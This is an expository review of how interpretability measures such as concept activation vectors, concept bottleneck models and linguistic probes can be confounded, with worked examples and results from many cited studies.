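Test accuracy does not reveal the problem because the test pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures and have the same typical backgrounds. If grass appears in 80 per cent of the pictures with horses and 20 per cent of those without, a probe that detects only grass will be 80 per cent accurate at finding "horses". Testing it on more pictures of the same kind will not show that it is detecting grass. *Decodability Is Not Validity* examines the same problem in language models by comparing how sensitive equally accurate probes are to a named irrelevant feature.

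The similarity of 0.62 may overstate the problem. The false positives were selected because their activations lie far along the first vector, so the second vector would be similar to the first even if the two shared only noise. Repeating the procedure with meaningless concepts, such as an arbitrary half of the pictures, would show how much similarity selection alone produces. But selection cannot explain the 74 per cent accuracy on new pictures.

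Some of the shared features may also belong to the concept. The false positives for "building" seem to depend on sky and those for "car" on roads and buildings, but those for "dog" seem to depend on features of other animals, many of which dogs also have. A probe that mistakes cats for dogs is too broad, but it hasn't learned the wrong thing the way a probe that mistakes empty roads for cars has.

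### Other probes and three kinds of measure

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried to repair a vector v by subtracting its component along the false-positive vector f. For vectors of length 1, the result is v − (v·f)f. After the subtraction, roads and vegetation were much less prominent in synthetic images generated to match the "car" vector.

They also compared five ways of finding a vector:

- **Classifier:** the ordinary probe.
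- **Mean difference:** the average activations of pictures with the concept minus the average of those without.
- **Segmentation:** a probe trained to match the outline of the object, position by position.
- **Mixed:** the average of the classifier and segmentation vectors.
- **Joint:** a probe trained on the classifier and segmentation objectives together.

Each probe came in two versions. At the layer studied, ResNet50 stores a grid of positions with many channels at each one. The standard probe has a separate weight for every channel at every position, while the position-free probe gives each channel the same weight everywhere. The standard "building" probe often relied on an upper corner of the picture, possibly to detect sky. The position-free probes did this much less.

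Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then proposed three kinds of measure to supplement accuracy. Hard accuracy is accuracy after replacing the background of each test picture with a random picture that lacks the concept. The segmentation score is the share of the probe's positive evidence that comes from positions inside the object's outline. Robustness is

R = 1 − average of |v·Δh| / ‖Δh‖,

where Δh is the change in activations after an edit that leaves the object in place, such as flipping the picture, removing its colour, adding noise or replacing the background. The table gives averages over five repetitions.

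| Probe | Version | Accuracy (%) | Hard accuracy (%) | Segmentation score (%) | Robustness to new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Standard | 82.9 | 55.1 | 16.1 | 0.938 |
| Mean difference | Standard | 80.4 | 53.5 | 14.3 | 0.908 |
| Segmentation | Standard | 63.3 | 59.0 | 23.1 | 0.990 |
| Mixed | Standard | 83.1 | 57.1 | 19.3 | 0.957 |
| Joint | Standard | 81.5 | 54.4 | 14.7 | 0.961 |
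| Classifier | Position-free | 84.8 | 57.1 | 18.6 | 0.957 |
| Mean difference | Position-free | 82.3 | 53.9 | 15.5 | 0.913 |
| Segmentation | Position-free | 72.8 | 60.7 | 22.5 | 0.993 |
| Mixed | Position-free | 84.8 | 58.6 | 20.5 | 0.968 |
| Joint | Position-free | 82.1 | 54.7 | 15.2 | 0.956 |

The standard classifier has much higher ordinary accuracy than the segmentation probe, so a researcher using that measure would choose the classifier, but the probe has higher hard accuracy. On new backgrounds, the classifier's accuracy falls from 33 percentage points above chance to 5. The segmentation probes lose less and score highest, though the best is only 61 per cent accurate. Position-free weights improve both kinds of accuracy for all five methods.

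Hard accuracy is probably the most informative of these measures, because it separates objects from their usual backgrounds. But a horse pasted into a random scene looks unlike anything in ResNet50's training data, so the network may fail to represent the horse. Checking whether ResNet50 still classifies pasted objects correctly would help show whether errors come from the vector or the network.

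The segmentation score needs to be compared with the object's share of the picture's area, which is the score a probe would get if its positive evidence were spread evenly over the picture. A score of 16 per cent is therefore poor for an object that fills a quarter of the picture but good for one that fills a twentieth.

The robustness values are less impressive than they look, because a direction chosen at random would score about 0.997, higher than every probe in the table, although it measures nothing. With images of the usual size, this layer of ResNet50 has about 100,000 activations, and in a space that large almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. The robustness values would be more informative alongside the vector's response to an edit that removes the object.

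### "Dog" vectors and dog breeds

The same study contains evidence that the vectors are not merely measures of background. ResNet50 distinguishes 1,000 classes, including more than 100 breeds of dog. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues took pictures of dogs and calculated, for each class, how often moving along a "dog" vector raised the network's prediction of that class. (Kim and colleagues had used pictures of the class being explained.)

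For dog breeds, the prediction rose about 70 per cent of the time. For most other classes, the figure was close to 50 per cent, as expected for an irrelevant concept. The pattern was similar for all the probing methods, including the ordinary classifier.

This is discriminant evidence that accuracy cannot provide, since there is no obvious reason why a vector for grass or living rooms would favour breeds of dog over other animals. It is consistent with the false-positive experiment if the vectors mix the concept with its usual surroundings. Running the test with the false-positive "dog" vector would show how strong the evidence is. If that vector also favoured dog breeds, the ordinary vector's result would be little help in telling whether it had learned dogs or only features that other animals share.

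The result also covers only one concept and depends on the layer. Several late layers showed no clear rise for dog breeds. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that the vectors in those layers match the concept poorly, since probes usually become more accurate in later layers. The common practice of choosing a layer by probe accuracy could therefore favour a worse vector.

### How the choice of pictures changes a vector

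If a vector measures a concept, a second vector trained on different pictures of that concept should measure it too. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, using a network that classifies scenes. For each of 32 concepts, they trained one vector on labelled photographs from ADE20k and another on labelled photographs from Pascal. The vectors detected their concepts well, on average ranking a picture with the concept above one without it 92 per cent of the time in ADE20k and 88 per cent in Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. The figure was 0.27 for "ceiling", 0.01 for "bag" and −0.02 for "rock".

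The contrast with Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' results is striking, although the two studies used different networks and training procedures. Vectors trained with and without horses had much in common when their pictures came from the same collection, but two "ceiling" vectors from different collections had little in common. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this is method variance. The collection of pictures acts as a method, and sharing a collection can make vectors more similar than sharing a concept does.

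As with the probes for different versions of Othello, however, two dissimilar vectors may still measure the same thing. If the activations have covariance matrix Σ, the readings from vectors v₁ and v₂ correlate at

v₁ᵀΣv₂ / √(v₁ᵀΣv₁ × v₂ᵀΣv₂).

The correlation between two vectors' readings equals their cosine similarity only when the activations are uncorrelated and equally variable. Otherwise, two nearly perpendicular vectors can still rank pictures in much the same order. Comparing the readings of both "ceiling" vectors on a third collection would be a better test of convergence than cosine similarity. Training two vectors on separate halves of one collection would show how much of the difference is noise.

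The choice of collection also changed the explanations. Ramaswamy and colleagues used a simpler method that relates the network's predictions directly to labelled concepts. It explained the class "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but by plaything and road with Pascal. With a method that names individual neurons, 60 of 123 neurons received very different names depending on the collection. One was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

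Ramaswamy and colleagues also questioned whether networks use such concepts at all. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" suggests that the network detects the toilet first, but "toilet", "shower" and "bathtub" were all harder to learn than "bathroom". The comparison somewhat favours "bathroom", because the scene network was trained specifically to recognise bathrooms, while simple probes learned the concepts from another network's activations. Still, a network that recognises bathrooms more reliably than toilets must be using something besides toilets.

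Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) showed in *Concept Activation Vectors* that the rather arbitrary choice of pictures without the concept can also strongly affect the vector, and that an attacker can exploit this.

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and built vectors for signs that dermatologists look for. The probes were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate when the negative examples were random pictures. Accuracy rose to 60 to 75 per cent when the negative examples were pictures in which an expert had marked the sign as absent. But with these negative examples, the vector for "regular vascular structures" was most similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures". A probe can separate regular structures from no structures by detecting vascular structures of any kind, so both vectors may have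 measured the same thing.

Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of concept scores was meaningful, because the vectors did not represent the signs they were named after. The scores still matched what a dermatologist would expect. With either set of negative examples, many irregular signs raised the network's melanoma score at layer after layer. A possible remedy is Kim and colleagues' "relative" vector, which separates one concept directly from a related one. If "regular" were trained against "irregular", detecting what they share would not help separate them.

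### Red triangles, layers and position

Nicolson and colleagues also built a set of artificial pictures, Elements, in which they controlled how colours, shapes and textures occurred together. They trained one network on pictures in which every combination was equally likely, and another on pictures in which triangles were the only red shapes. Both networks had to recognise striped triangles, whatever their colour.

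In the first network, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high concept scores for this class at several layers. In the second, "red" also scored highly. But the second network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles, so it probably did not rely on redness. The "red" vector had become similar to the "triangle" vector, so its score reflected the effect of triangles. An explanation based on this score would mislead a user into thinking that the network relies on red.

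The overlap between vectors can also be negative. Each object in Elements has only one colour, and the "red" vector pointed partly away from "blue" and "green", so it represented "red and not blue or green". In photographs of faces, the vectors for "beard" and "necktie" overlap because both often appear in pictures of men. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adjusts such vectors until they are perpendicular. This makes it easier to edit one concept without changing the other, but the vectors can still have the wrong names.

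A concept's score can change from positive to negative between layers. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer of an Elements network and a negative influence at the next, although shape probes were more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer tested. An even split between layers with positive and negative influence was uncommon, occurring for 5.5 per cent of the concept and class pairs in Elements and 2.1 per cent in a ResNet50 trained on photographs. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that vectors at different layers represent different aspects of a concept, and recommend testing several layers.

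A vector can also encode position. If the striped objects in the training pictures are always on the left, the vector may represent "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues exploited this by training separate left and right vectors for a network that had to recognise striped triangles only on the left. The left vectors scored highly, while the right ones often did no better than random vectors. To check whether an ordinary vector depends on position, they compare the size of its weights at different positions in the picture.

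### Stable scores for the wrong concept

*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) examines how much a concept score varies when a researcher repeats the analysis with new random pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau proved under mild assumptions that the variance of the concept activation vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures, and their experiments with images, text and tables agreed. But the concept score often did not become more stable as N grew, because it counts only whether each picture's estimated sensitivity is positive or negative. If a concept has no real effect on the class score for a picture, the estimated sensitivity is a small number that is as likely to be positive as negative, however large N is. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the score over many runs.

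Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, instead recommend training one vector on all the pictures and replacing the count of signs with a smooth score. In their main version, each picture contributes Φ(S/τ), where S is the sensitivity, τ is its standard deviation across possible samples of training pictures, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A clearly positive sensitivity counts as almost 1, a clearly negative one as almost 0, and one near zero as about a half.

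Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds labelled with attributes. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so a vector for an attribute may partly represent the species. They therefore compared the scores with two reference vectors, one from all the reference pictures pooled and one that compared birds with and without the attribute within each species. The smooth scores matched the pooled reference well but the within-species reference less well. Increasing the number of training pictures from 40 to 400 made the scores more stable, but for some smooth versions the error against the within-species reference grew slightly, because the scores settled more consistently on a direction that partly represented species.

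## Bird attributes in models built to reason through concepts

Researchers look for concept activation vectors in networks that are already trained, and such a network may never have represented the concept. A concept bottleneck model is instead built to score each concept on a fixed list and predict its answer from those scores alone. The Pong agents described earlier work this way, using formulas that compute distances from true positions. For photographs, however, a network has to learn the scores, so researchers need to test whether each score measures the concept it is named after.

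In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) studied the design on knee X-rays and on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Their bird model computes f(g(x)), where g turns a photograph x into scores for 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and f turns the scores into a species. Each prediction seems to come with an explanation, such as that the model predicted "cardinal" because its scores for "red wing" and "cone-shaped bill" were high. A user who sees a wrong score can also correct it and get a new prediction.

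Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. Independent training fits f using the true attributes. Sequential training fits g first, then fits f using g's scores. Joint training fits both at once, minimising the species error plus λ times the attribute error. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Species | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0 | 96.6 |
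| Sequential | 75.7 | 96.6 |
| Joint | 80.1 | 96.9 |
| Ordinary network with linear probes | 82.5 | 90.7 |

Joint training looks like the best choice because it predicts the attributes best and loses little species accuracy. Koh and colleagues took high attribute accuracy as a sign that the scores align with the true concepts, but the horse probes showed that an accurate score can also contain other information.

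### How one score can carry two attributes

A score leaks when it carries information beyond the attribute it is named after. Suppose that half of all birds have red wings, that half of the birds in each group have hooked bills, and that a model's "red wing" score is

s = 0.32 + 0.30W + 0.06B,

where W is 1 for a red wing and B is 1 for a hooked bill. A red-winged bird scores 0.62 if its bill is straight and 0.68 if it is hooked. Other birds score 0.32 or 0.38. With a cut-off of 0.5, the score is right about every wing.

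Two red-winged species may differ only in their bills. If f computes 200(s − 0.65), the result is 6 for one species (s = 0.68) and −6 for the other (s = 0.62). Converted into a probability, either result identifies the right species with more than 99 per cent confidence. The displayed explanation is "red wing: present" in both cases, although the prediction depended on the bill.

Joint training rewards this leakage. For red-winged birds, using the two scores instead of 0.65 for both raises the average of the usual attribute loss, −ln s, from 0.431 to 0.432, but lowers the species loss from 0.693, the value for guessing, to 0.002. Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for birds, which makes the attribute loss count for even less. Models with more confident scores, such as 0.992 and 0.998, can leak in the same way.

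Leakage also makes user corrections unreliable. If a user confirms that the wing is red by setting its score to 1, f's result rises to 70, which makes the model predict a hooked bill with certainty, even if the bill is straight.

The multitrait-multimethod matrix would not reveal the problem. The score correlates 0.98 with wing colour and only 0.20 with bill shape, so it easily passes Campbell and Fiske's comparisons, yet anyone who knows the code can recover bill shape from it perfectly. A test of discriminant validity for a score that feeds another network has to cover everything that network could extract, including information that barely affects the correlation.

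### Predicting the answer from the wrong concepts

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can occur without joint training. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only scores for "is a four" and "is a five". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so the true concepts were no help and accuracy should have been 50 per cent. They trained a network to produce the concept scores before it had any access to the odd-or-even task. A second network then reached 69 per cent accuracy from the scores alone.

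Mahinpei and colleagues explain that the concept score for "four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four", so it also reflects roughly where the image lies among all the digits. The score had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images varied most, and that position alone predicted whether the digit was odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy.

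They then built a task from three independent yes-or-no concepts, in which the answer is "yes" if at least two are true. A jointly trained model had labelled scores for only two of the concepts. They measured performance by AUC, the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one. The best possible AUC from two true concepts is 0.875, but the model reached 0.999. Each of its two scores predicted the missing third concept with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas a score that reflected only its own concept would have had an AUC of 0.5. Even with labels for all three concepts, each score still predicted the others with an AUC above 0.6.

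Medical images gave a similar result. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models to grade arthritis from knee X-rays through one concept at a time, and compared them with a predictor given the concept's true value. The jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50 grades, depending on the concept, while the predictor given true values had errors of 0.59 to 0.80. Adding the other nine concepts to the best one-concept model reduced its error only from 0.44 to 0.42, so the single score evidently contained most of the information the model used for grading. Sequential models had errors of 0.56 to 0.76, much closer to those of the predictor given true values.

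In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) estimated how accurately a bird's species can be identified from its attributes alone. The best classifier given only an annotator's labels for 112 attributes in each photograph was correct 37.5 per cent of the time. A joint bottleneck model trained on the same annotations reached 58.2 per cent. Because the annotations contain mistakes and record only yes or no, a model that sees the photograph could legitimately do somewhat better, but the gap of about 20 points still needs an explanation.

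A concept embedding model, a popular variant, reached a still higher 67.5 per cent. It represents each attribute by a vector of numbers but displays a single score for it. A linear classifier given only the displayed scores reached 52.2 per cent, while one given the vectors reached 68.6. Much of the species information is therefore in the vectors but not in the scores that a user would inspect.

### Does "tail colour" depend on the tail?

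A score can also have the wrong name because it responds to the wrong part of the bird. Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image affects a score. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) also found that models could make predictions about bird parts that were not visible. Margeloiu and colleagues caution that saliency methods may be ill-suited to these models, so tests that change the photograph are more convincing. Saralajew and colleagues cite such tests from *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), in which masking part of the picture changed the attribute accuracy of two kinds of concept model by at most 3.5 percentage points, whether or not the attribute concerned that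 part.

The labels encourage this behaviour. CUB's annotators described each photograph separately, but Koh and colleagues replaced their noisy judgements with a majority vote for each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as black-winged, including one whose wings are out of view. A model can then get every attribute right by recognising the species and assigning its typical attributes. The "black wings" label therefore records whether a bird belongs to a species that usually has black wings, which is not quite the construct its name suggests.

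Saralajew and colleagues found that the majority labels agree with the annotators on only about 82 per cent of attribute judgements, and on 84 per cent of those the annotators were surest of. They conclude that a model can score well above 82 per cent on the majority labels only by predicting attributes from the species. This conclusion is slightly too strong, since some of the disagreements are annotators' errors, but accuracies near 97 per cent are hard to explain any other way.

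They then limited how much of the photograph each score could use by taking it from the small square patch that best matched the attribute. They used a linear classifier to measure how well the scores identified the species. The models used majority labels, and the figures are percentages.

| Patch size | Attribute accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 95.8 | 72.1 |
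| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 15.9 |

Saralajew and colleagues infer that most of the species information in whole-picture scores comes from outside the relevant patch, but their comparison has two confounds. Under majority labels, each species has its own combination of attributes, so a perfect set of attribute scores would identify every species, and lower attribute accuracy must reduce species accuracy to some extent. The local models also use a different type of network.

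Small patches made it possible to find where each score came from, but this was often the wrong part of the bird. With majority labels, the highest-scoring patch lay near the correct part for 80 per cent of head attributes but only 18 per cent of body attributes. The model was often using the head, which is distinctive in most species, to score the rest of the bird. Training on the annotators' labels for each photograph narrowed the gap, to 59 per cent for head attributes and 46 per cent for body attributes, but the figures for tails and legs were only 8 and 4 per cent.

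Blurring parts of the bird gave causal evidence about discriminant validity by comparing the effect of blurring the named part with that of blurring an unrelated part. In the local model, blurring the named part lowered the score by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, which was 0.153 more than blurring an unrelated part. The drop was 0.755 for the head and only 0.135 for other parts. The concept embedding model failed the test almost completely, since blurring the named part lowered the score by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, just 0.003 more than blurring an unrelated part. Yet the same blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4 per cent of cases.

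### Impurity scores

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, turned the search for hidden attributes into a number. For k attributes, they build a k-by-k table π(ĉ, c). The entry in row i and column j is the AUC of a small network trained to predict true attribute j from score i. A second table, π(c, c), uses the true attributes in place of the scores. The oracle impurity score is

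OIS = (2/k) × ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It ranges from 0, when each score predicts the attributes exactly as well as the true values do, to 1.

The diagonal of the first table measures convergent validity, and the other entries measure discriminant validity. Subtracting the second table allows for attributes that occur together in real birds, so a "black wing" score may predict black tails as well as actual black wings do, but no better. In the wing-and-bill example, the "red wing" score predicts the bill with an AUC of 1 instead of 0.5. If the bill score is pure, the OIS is (2/2) × 0.5 = 0.5.

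To check the OIS, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built two sets of scores for five mildly correlated concepts. In both sets, absent concepts scored between 0 and 0.05 and present ones between 0.95 and 1. In the pure set, the value within each range was random. In the impure set, they divided each range into 16 slices and used the slice to encode the other four concepts. The OIS was 4.7 per cent for the pure set and 22.6 per cent for the impure one. The mutual information gap, a standard measure of how well a representation separates its factors, was 99.93 per cent for both.

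An OIS of 22.6 per cent is surprisingly low for scores that encode everything. With the correlations used in the experiment, one true concept predicts another with an AUC of about 0.58. A perfect decoder would raise all 20 off-diagonal entries to 1, and the OIS would be (2/5) × √20 × 0.42, or about 75 per cent. The small network apparently recovered only part of the encoded information. A low OIS therefore shows that one decoder recovered little, and a stronger one might recover more. A high OIS is also ambiguous, because a score that predicts its own attribute badly raises it too.

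Information about an attribute can also be spread over several scores that each carry little of it. The niche impurity score measures this by predicting each attribute from the scores whose correlation with it is below a threshold, then averaging the AUC over attributes and thresholds. It was 66.3 per cent for the pure set and 72.4 per cent for the impure one. Unlike the OIS, it does not adjust for how well the true attributes predict one another, which is probably why even the pure set scored well above 50 per cent.

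Impurity affected whether correcting a model's concepts improved its answers. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained two models with similar accuracy, one passing on its concept predictions as probabilities and the other as unbounded scores. Setting randomly chosen concepts to their correct values improved the first model's answers but worsened those of the second, which had higher impurity on both measures.

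### Measuring leaked information

Newer measures use mutual information, I(a; y), the amount by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about y. *CBM-Bench* (2026) computes concept-to-label leakage for each concept as

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

where ĉ is the score, c the true concept, y the label and H(y) the total uncertainty about the label. If the four combinations of wing and bill are four equally common species, H(y) is 2 bits. True wing colour supplies 1 bit and the leaky score supplies both, so the CTL is 0.5. This is a discriminant test in which the species is the other construct. Interconcept leakage makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts.

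In a single training run for each model, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found CTL values of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck model, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.108 for a probabilistic version. A fourth model, ECBM, had a value of 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept scores do not explain its answers, though they may be pure.

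Several other measures start from concepts that should be useless:

- *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) ranks concepts by how weakly their true values correlate with the label. It then averages how much more accurately the learned scores predict the label than the true values do, as it adds concepts in that order.
- Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025), in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure how much irrelevant concepts contribute to a decision.
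- *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concepts, after which a model that relies on their meaning should perform at chance. One existing model stayed well above chance because it could read the class from its continuous scores.

*CBM-Bench* also measures purity, which is how much better the best-matching score matches a true concept than the second-best score does. This is close to Campbell and Fiske's discriminant criteria, but it doesn't account for real correlations between attributes, so two attributes that usually occur together would get low purity even if the scores were perfect.

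Estimates of information depend on the decoder, as impurity scores do. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the choice of classifier affected the stability of their own leakage measure. A "tail colour" score that the model derives entirely from the head could also have an OIS and a CTL of zero, provided that it predicted tail colour accurately and carried no other information. Only a test that changes the photograph, such as blurring, would reveal that the score came from the head.

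### Repairs and what they cost

Rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes the difference between 0.62 and 0.68. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts gave no information about the answer. Accuracy was high with the original soft scores, but rounding them lowered it to about 50 per cent, as it should have.

Rounding is less effective with 112 attributes, because a pattern of yes-or-no errors can also identify a species. When Saralajew and colleagues rounded the scores of the joint model trained on annotators' labels, a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying species from them fell from 57.2 to 52.1 per cent, still far above the 37.5 per cent achievable from the annotations. With majority labels, it fell only from 69.0 to 68.5 per cent. Mahinpei and colleagues had already found that even a modest number of meaningless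 yes-or-no concepts can capture a good deal about the data.

Separate training doesn't reward the model for encoding extra species information in the scores, but it lowered species accuracy by about four percentage points in Koh and colleagues' results. With sequential training, f can still use any information the scores happen to contain, as the experiment with fours and fives showed. Independent training prevents this while f is learning, because f then receives only true attributes.

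An unsupervised side channel gives the model extra, unnamed units for whatever the list of concepts omits, in the hope that the named scores will stay pure. When Mahinpei and colleagues added one unit for their missing third concept, it did not consistently learn that concept and sometimes picked up the other two. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, combined a side channel with yes-or-no concepts. They report better accuracy without harm to the concept predictions or to corrections. The cost is that the named concepts no longer explain the whole answer. Their completeness score estimates the share that they do explain:

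C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x).

It is 1 if the photograph x adds nothing about the label once the concepts are known. The user can also switch the side channel off and accept lower accuracy.

Making the concept scores uncorrelated does not stop them from carrying information about other concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues tested concept whitening, which decorrelates the scores during training, and could still predict each concept from the units assigned to the others. This is possible because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other.

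### When dependence is legitimate

Some dependence between concept scores is appropriate, because attributes in CUB are highly correlated and some concepts, such as fur and scales in animals, exclude each other. Havasi and colleagues therefore let their model predict each concept from the image and the concepts it had already predicted, and found that both the concept predictions and the effects of corrections became more accurate. Forcing every pair of scores to be independent would make them worse measures of correlated attributes.

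Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, goes further and argues that leakage is often necessary because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. Leakage is benign, on this account, if the model's internal representation has two parts. One part holds the information about each named concept in a known place, where a user can change it. The other holds the information about the label that the named concepts lack. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training loss,

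L = average of −log P(y | all named concepts set to their true values),

which penalises wrong answers after a full set of corrections.

The test case was a bird model with only 22 named attributes and 500 unnamed units. It was 73.3 per cent accurate, compared with 47.6 per cent for an independently trained model without the unnamed units. The two models predicted the attributes about equally well (AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939), but the first gained more from corrections. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model, and on average 4.3 were the same. Without the extra loss, the average was 2.0.

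This is good evidence that a leaky model can respond sensibly to corrections, but weaker evidence that the named attributes explain the model's answers. The combined effect of the 500 unnamed units could outweigh five large weights, and those units presumably account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a pure model with an incomplete list doesn't offer a fuller one. That seems right as long as the user knows the explanation is partial.

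Neither defence covers a "tail colour" score that depends on the head. Head and tail colours may well be correlated in nature, but a score inferred from the head does not measure the tail. Males and females often differ in plumage, and CUB's annotators recorded what they saw in each photograph, so a researcher could select birds whose tails differ from the majority label for their species. For these birds, the score should match the tail in the photograph if it measures tail colour, and the majority label if it reflects species instead.

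## Grammar, sentiment and survey questions in text models

A probe can label a word "noun" correctly by recognising the word, just as a bird model can get "black wings" right by recognising the species. Many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so the probe can repeat the label it saw for that word in training, which makes high accuracy poor evidence that the network represents grammar.

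### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can memorise. They trained probes to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, using activations from ELMo, an early language model whose activations for a word depend on the rest of the sentence. For the control task, they assigned a random tag to every word in the vocabulary. If "cat" is assigned the adverb tag, every "cat" in the data counts as an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag.

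The table shows percentage accuracy on both kinds of tag, and selectivity, which is the difference between the two accuracies. Selectivity in this sense is narrower than selectivity for one concept over all others.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
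| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so its extra flexibility mainly helps the probe memorise. The probe with this layer also tended to tag "Systems" in a company's name as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it picked up separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun" and combined them itself.

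Selectivity can rank layers differently from accuracy. Linear probes were 97.2 per cent accurate on ELMo's first layer, 96.6 per cent on its second and 96.3 per cent on an untrained network. But selectivity was highest on the second layer (31.4), followed by the first (26.0) and the untrained network (20.6). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on what ELMo has learned about grammar.

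A large gap between a probe's accuracy on real part-of-speech tags and its accuracy on random ones makes it unlikely that the probe has merely memorised a tag for each word, while a small gap shows only that it could have. Neither result rules out that the probe detects some other property that accompanies the real tags, because the random tags depend only on the word. For example, a probe that detected whether the previous word was "the" would be useless for random tags but fairly good at finding nouns, so it would look selective even though it was not measuring whether a word is a noun. The gap also does not show whether the network uses part of speech.

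Some researchers dispute the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task is unlike language because "love" can be a noun or a verb but always keeps the same random tag, so the best probe for the task only memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that gets the tags by prompting the language model. The method scored 74.5 per cent on random tags, 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By this measure, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite.

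The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. If it did, a probe should learn random tags equally well from any activations. But in Hewitt and Liang's results, the same linear probe scored 75.7 per cent on random tags with the untrained network and 65.2 per cent with ELMo's second layer. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) does not subtract control accuracy. It counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits that describe the probe, so memorising tags increases the total.

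A control task is more informative when its labels follow a specific rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would produce the right answer when patched into the model. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by using position alone. One control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. This kept the link between position and success but removed any others. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one language model and 0.263 for another, so position cannot fully explain their performance. A control that gave each word a random tag could not have shown this.

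### Removing a property

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a model uses a property by removing that property from the activations and observing the model's behaviour. The study used BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words. The removal method trains a linear probe for the property, deletes the directions the probe relies on, and trains a new probe on what is left. It repeats these steps until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

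They applied this to BERT's last layer and had the output stage predict each word. BERT could see the word it was predicting, so it was right about 94 per cent of the time before any removal. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions. The accuracies below are in per cent.

| Property | Most common label | Probe | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
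|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
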